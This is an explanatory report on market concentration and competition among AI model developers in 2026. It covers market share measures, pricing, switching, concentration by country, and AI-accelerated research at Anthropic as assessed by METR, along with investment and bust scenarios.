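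These data are hard to merge into one set of market shares. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines four possible measures: revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic. He argues that people deploy models in so many ways that it is difficult to find data that cover the whole market in a common unit.

Three invented customers illustrate the problem:

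| Customer | Turnover | Tokens | Downloads | Web visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student who uses a free chatbot every day | None | Few | None | Many |
| A software company whose programs send requests to a closed model | High | Many | None | None |
| A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers | None | Many, but unreported | One | None |

A ranking by web traffic would favour a company with a popular chatbot, such as OpenAI. It would miss the software company entirely, although that one customer may bring in as much money as thousands of students. Half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, according to 凤凰网, so a traffic ranking would leave out much of the other half.

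The hospital that runs a model itself is the hardest case to measure. The model competes with closed ones, because the hospital would otherwise have bought answers from a company like Anthropic. But the model's developer earns nothing from this use, and no outsider knows how many tokens the model produces. Download counts don't help, since one download can serve a whole hospital group or go unused. If the hospital paid a host to run the same model, analysts would have to decide whether to count that revenue in the host's market share or the developer's.

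Competition lawyers usually define a market, measure each company's share and judge whether anyone has market power. Thomas argues that where nobody can measure the shares comprehensively, these three steps merge into a single analysis of how competition works. An authority would then consider effects more than a company's size. He also calls for more empirical research, particularly surveys. For example, a survey could ask the hospital what it would do if its host raised prices by 10%, which would reveal more than a count of downloads.

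### A high share is not the same as market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices well above cost, or quality below what competition would produce, without losing too many customers. A company with a large market share can still have little market power if others can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. Akimitsu accepts this and cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because an efficient company wins customers.

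A textbook model named after Antoine Augustin Cournot connects the two directly. In it, companies sell identical products and compete by deciding how much to produce. The average margin over the cost of one more unit, as a share of the price, is then

(HHI / 10,000) / e

where e is the percentage by which total sales fall if the price rises by 1%. With e = 2, an index of 1,149 implies a margin of about 6%, and one of 5,336 implies about 27%. But if the same companies compete by undercutting each other's prices, the margin is zero in both cases. Someone who knows only the index therefore can't infer the margin without also knowing how the companies compete.

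*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard instead of a single number, with indices for market power, entry, innovation, changes in companies' positions, switching and access to important inputs. The weights on these indices can vary between technologies and over time. This makes sense for a market as changeable as AI, but an authority still has to choose the weights, and a company under investigation will probably dispute them.

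### Prices and margins

Anthropic can charge about four times as much per token as other developers, which is the best evidence in these data that a model developer has some market power. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic's models may just be worth more to buyers. Customers also pay extra for OpenAI's best models. GPT-6 Astra costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kitson reports that Astra accounted for a third of all spending on OpenAI's models two days after appearing on Vercel's service.

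Average prices on Vercel's service fell by 23.2% in August, mostly because customers moved some of their work to cheaper models, which lowers the average even when no seller changes its prices. Among heavier users, those with over 10 million tokens in each of July and August, the median price per token fell by only 7.6%. Developers did lower prices in 2026. The Straits Times attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive cuts, and Anthropic's price reductions and discounts also reduced its revenue.

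Some of the lowest prices may not last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), an analyst's note, describes them as below the cost of running the models and calls the price war "subsidized, not won". If sellers are losing money on every token, today's prices make the market look more competitive than it will be after some of them give up.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to be earning monopoly profits. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period and exceeded its revenue, according to 凤凰网. But a company can also lose money now because it expects market power later, and investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion presumably expect large profits eventually.

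The memory market has an HHI of 4,174, lower than the figure for Anthropic and OpenAI alone, yet the average price of ordinary working memory rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Demand for memory grew much faster than supply, which would have raised prices even with 20 suppliers. Demand for AI models was also growing fast, but their developers were cutting prices.

### Switching and changes of leader

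Model developers' customers can leave much more easily than the developers can leave their suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, writes that Anthropic is locked into very large contracts for computing capacity, while its customers can leave at any time. Many of those customers also use a competitor. a16z cites data on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% used both. On Vercel's service, the heaviest users divide their work among more than 30 models on average.

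New models also replace old ones quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — June 2026* (2026), DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, though its share of spending stayed near 1%. On OpenRouter, a new model from the Chinese company Tencent became the third most used over a 30-day period, and then its weekly traffic fell 65% from one week to the next.

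Newcomers can find customers fast, too. Almost 13% of paying teams on Vercel's service tried Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI, within 24 hours of its release. Jev makes structured decisions inside other software and can't write text, so it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI only on some tasks. Trying a new model for a day also costs very little, and the figure doesn't show how many of those teams kept using it.

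A customer who switches models doesn't necessarily switch companies. Claude Fable 5's share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, as nine out of ten teams that used it cut back. The most common replacement was Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much. Anthropic, which makes both models, has received at least 61% of spending there in every month since December. Changing supplier on that service is about as easy as it can be, so customers probably didn't stay because of contracts or technical obstacles. They seem to prefer Anthropic's models, and a competitor with a better one could presumably win them over.

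Revenue figures support that view. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had almost three-quarters of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Within a year, Anthropic had nearly two-thirds. Over that time, the HHI for the two companies fell from about 6,100 to 5,300, which still indicates a highly concentrated market and doesn't reflect the change of leader.

### Concentration by country

The market for models looks much more concentrated by country than by company. Akimitsu counts frontier model releases in Epoch AI's records. By company, the concentration index was about 490 in 2025. By country, it rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. If two countries each released half of the models, the index would be 5,000.

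The 2026 figure is shaky because it covers only 23 models, released up to July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of about 4,040. That is still more than twice the American threshold. All other countries together released about a tenth of the models. Both the company and country figures count a model that hardly anyone uses the same as one with millions of customers, so they are a better guide to who can build such models than to the market.

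Use is equally lopsided. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, and American developers for 33%. Squaring those shares and adding them gives about 5,450, compared with 1,149 when the same traffic is divided by company. Chinese models have led OpenRouter's weekly count since the spring, according to Yicai Global, but their developers have had trouble making money from it. The ranking by revenue is almost certainly the reverse, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both American.

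Akimitsu considers concentration by company a matter for competition authorities and concentration by country a matter for export controls and industrial policy. A merger review can stop one American developer from buying another, but it can't create a third country that makes leading models. A dozen competing suppliers give a business in Brazil or Germany less security than they seem to if two governments could restrict nearly all of them.

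But open-weight models are harder to cut off than gallium. A chip maker that loses its supply of the metal has to stop production once its stocks run out. If China stopped its developers from publishing new models, companies abroad could keep using the copies they already had, unless their own governments forbade it. Those copies would gradually become outdated, though.

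## Whether a lead grows or wears away

A company's market share on a single date doesn't show whether its lead will last. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue within a year, which suggests that leads in AI wear away quickly. Future leads might grow instead, because revenue pays for computing power, users supply data, and AI models do a growing share of the research behind new models.

A feedback loop makes a company's lead grow only if it adds to the lead faster than copying reduces it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is four months ahead of its nearest competitor. If its advantages add 30% to the lead each year and copying removes 50%, the lead shrinks by 20% a year and is down to about 1.3 months after five years. If the advantages add 50% and copying removes 30%, the lead grows to about ten months over the same period.

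### Revenue and computing power

A company with better models earns more, buys more compute with the money and can then train even better models. Anthropic, for example, signed large compute deals with Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and xAI as its sales took off in early 2026. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, because Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace now that it is so large. Its third-quarter growth of 47% would amount to only 4.7-fold over a full year.

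The link from compute to a lasting lead is weaker. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue, and at the end of that year it used about 1.5 times as much compute. If more revenue and compute reliably produced a growing lead, OpenAI should have pulled away. Anthropic also rents its machines from companies that make their own models, so some of its money goes to competitors.

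Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic could come to use most of the world's AI compute. In an example from Epoch AI, the two together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33). The last column shows how much the result depends on that difference in growth.

| Years from the start | Share if the two grow a third faster than the total | Share if they grow a tenth faster |
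|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 22% |
| 2 | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | 47% | 27% |
| 4 | 63% | 29% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |

Epoch AI rounds the five-year figure to about 80% and calls the illustration naive. The share would pass 100% in a sixth year, so the two companies' growth would have to slow before then. If Google, Meta and xAI also grew faster than the total, the spare capacity would run out sooner.

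After that, the leading companies could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. Epoch AI estimates that spending on chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the world economy's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Without that speed-up, it still doesn't expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add chips every year and the chips would keep improving.

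A slowdown would remove one of the leaders' advantages but would not end the concentration. Two companies could stop extending their lead and still use 80% of the machines.

### What users teach a model

When a programmer accepts one suggestion from a model and deletes another, the company can record the choice and train the next model to make more suggestions like the first. The better model attracts more programmers, who make more choices. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats this kind of learning as a possible source of increasing returns, which would strengthen companies with better AI. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure the effect.

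The evidence suggests that user data adds only modestly to a developer's lead. xAI reached the top three while it still had very few users to learn from, and several Chinese developers with small businesses are only months behind. Models also tend to learn less from each additional piece of feedback. User data may matter more for long office tasks, because the web contains few records of how people do them, but nobody has published a good measurement of this.

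### AI that speeds up AI research

A company can use its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, and so finish a better model sooner. The better model then speeds up the research further. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, partly because of this process, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

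The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

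METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores grew 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

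*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026, Associated Press) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused most of it, perhaps 80%, and found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or compute, holding back progress. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

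The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval implies. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or that other developers tune their models more to benchmarks. The tests also cover tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

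Readers can't check the judgement that AI caused most of the change, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could accelerate other developers, which implies that it thinks competitors could copy at least some of what it has learned. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable.

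### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why doubling the pace of progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If compute still adds only one, better methods have to add three for the total to double from two to four, so researchers must find them three times as fast.

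Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple formula Cotra uses, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute. Tripling that rate with the same compute therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. They also find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra very tentatively estimates that each researcher would now have to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

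Other estimates agree less closely. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that programming agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. In April, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help about ten times as much as it did then to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times and argues that a speed-up that large would much more than double progress. If Anthropic was right, a 12-fold speed-up is too small to explain METR's result.

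Faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen the leader's advantage. Suppose a company is three months ahead and only that company doubles its pace. In a year it makes two years' worth of progress while its competitor makes one, so its lead grows from three months to 15, measured at the competitor's pace. If both double their pace, the gap in capability stays the same but the competitor covers it in half the time, so the lead shrinks to a month and a half.

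METR studied only Anthropic, so its assessment doesn't establish which of these is happening. OpenAI's models also began improving much faster at prediction in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up. Developers outside the leading laboratories may face the larger danger, because they can't use the newest models until somebody sells or publishes them.

### Models that outsiders can't use

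Suppose a company finishes a new model and for two months uses it only for its own research. It doesn't sell access to the model, so its share of revenue or traffic doesn't change. If the model doubles the pace of research, the company gains two extra months of progress, which customers notice only when it releases a later model. The leader's advantage could therefore be growing even while the market looks increasingly competitive.

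Some of Anthropic's acceleration was invisible from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump, with Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

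Company reports can also give outsiders an outdated picture. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged that the report published in August understated the acceleration.

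Companies sometimes withhold models for safety reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A startup that can afford such a model may still be unable to buy it. This limit comes from a company's choice rather than the cost of deep learning, so cheaper chips wouldn't remove it.

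The pause could increase or reduce Anthropic's lead, because the company gives up sales but its researchers can keep using the models. Anthropic has also limited its own research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

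The effect may be smaller than it sounds, because research on a smaller scale continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later ones more capable. If a new model would speed up research by 10%, Anthropic would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting.

Competition limits how long one company can hold back. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but that it can't do so indefinitely and stay ahead. Lifland (2026) makes a similar point about countries in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. A law could slow every company it covers at once, and Amodei proposes one with speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

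### How leads have worn away

So far, copying has usually worn away leads faster than the feedback loops have built them up. By late 2024, more than a dozen laboratories had built models better than the original GPT-4, and open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. The companies that fell behind had plenty of money and users.

People who change jobs help competitors catch up, because they remember which experiments failed. Recruitment also spreads practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the same practice.

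This history may be a poor guide to the next few years, because most of it comes from a time when AI did little of the research and models improved more slowly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the length of the tasks that models can complete now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a developer three months behind the leader has a model that can complete tasks just over half as long as the leader's model can.

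### Dependence on other people's money

Leading developers and their suppliers also need investors to keep funding them. West (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. Analysts at Morgan Stanley expect the big technology companies to spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but to generate only half of that in cash.

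Borrowing can fill the gap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) reports that Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged another $30 billion of debt through a joint venture that kept it off Meta's balance sheet. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who studies financial manias, told the magazine that such complicated arrangements are typical of bubbles. However, *The Capex Cycle* (2026), which compares the AI build-out with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, finds that companies still pay for most of it from their operating cash flow. Both accounts can be right if the richest companies are only starting to need large loans.

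Some of the money comes from suppliers. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* describes chip makers that invest in AI laboratories, which use the money to buy more chips. By late 2025 Nvidia had dozens of financing and equity arrangements with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. These deals could make a downturn worse, because if Nvidia invested less, its customers would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would have less to invest.

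### What a bust would do

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the sharp drop in early November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres. The leading developers could still raise money, and Anthropic's shares started trading later that month.

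An AI bust could make the largest companies stronger. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt railroads after the financial panic of 1873, and how seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of US track by the early 1900s.

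Google, Amazon and Microsoft could do the same in AI. They have profitable businesses outside AI, own shares in the leading independent laboratories and rent them machines. OpenAI loses more than it earns, and Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If investors stopped funding one of these laboratories, a company that already rents it machines would be an obvious buyer. Regulators might also react too late. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcing competition law after the event can't keep pace with technology markets.

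A bust might help newcomers instead by leaving cheap machines behind. After the telecoms crash, companies could use fibre-optic cables that others had paid for. AI showed small signs of this in November, when rents for some of Nvidia's best chips fell sharply. But *The Capex Cycle* notes that AI's expensive hardware wears out or becomes outdated sooner than fibre did, so newcomers would have to use the surplus quickly. They would also need to raise money while investors were frightened.

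Princeton CITP doubts that the benefits would spread as widely after an AI bust as they did after earlier booms, but suggests that open-weight models could be the useful thing a bust leaves behind. Model files don't wear out, and cheap chips would make the models cheaper to run. A bust could therefore let more companies run models while leaving fewer able to train new ones.

### Four possible markets

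*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with openings for application makers |
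| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Companies with their own data and knowledge of an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading AI laboratories |

In the Generic AI scenario, AI resembles medicines whose patents have expired. In the Brent Crude AI scenario, named after a type of oil, customers don't care whose tokens they buy, but few companies can afford to produce them. Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario justifies the leading laboratories' very high valuations, because in the others they can't expect the profits of a secure oligopoly.

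Today's market has features of more than one scenario. Programmers pay Anthropic several times the usual price per token, as expected in Big AI. For simple jobs like summarising emails, many models are good enough and several companies host them, which is closer to Generic AI. If AI-assisted research lets one or two companies widen their lead, more work will probably move towards Big AI. If competitors keep copying the leaders within months but training stays expensive, Brent Crude AI seems more likely.

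Gahntz sees a risk of concentration in all four scenarios, though at different stages of production. He therefore favours policies that help in most of them, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers and attaching conditions to public spending on AI. He also concludes that companies supplying chips and computing capacity win in every scenario. That seems too strong a claim about companies that buy chips to rent them out. If demand is lower than expected, they still have to pay for machines that lose value every month, while their customers can rent elsewhere for less.
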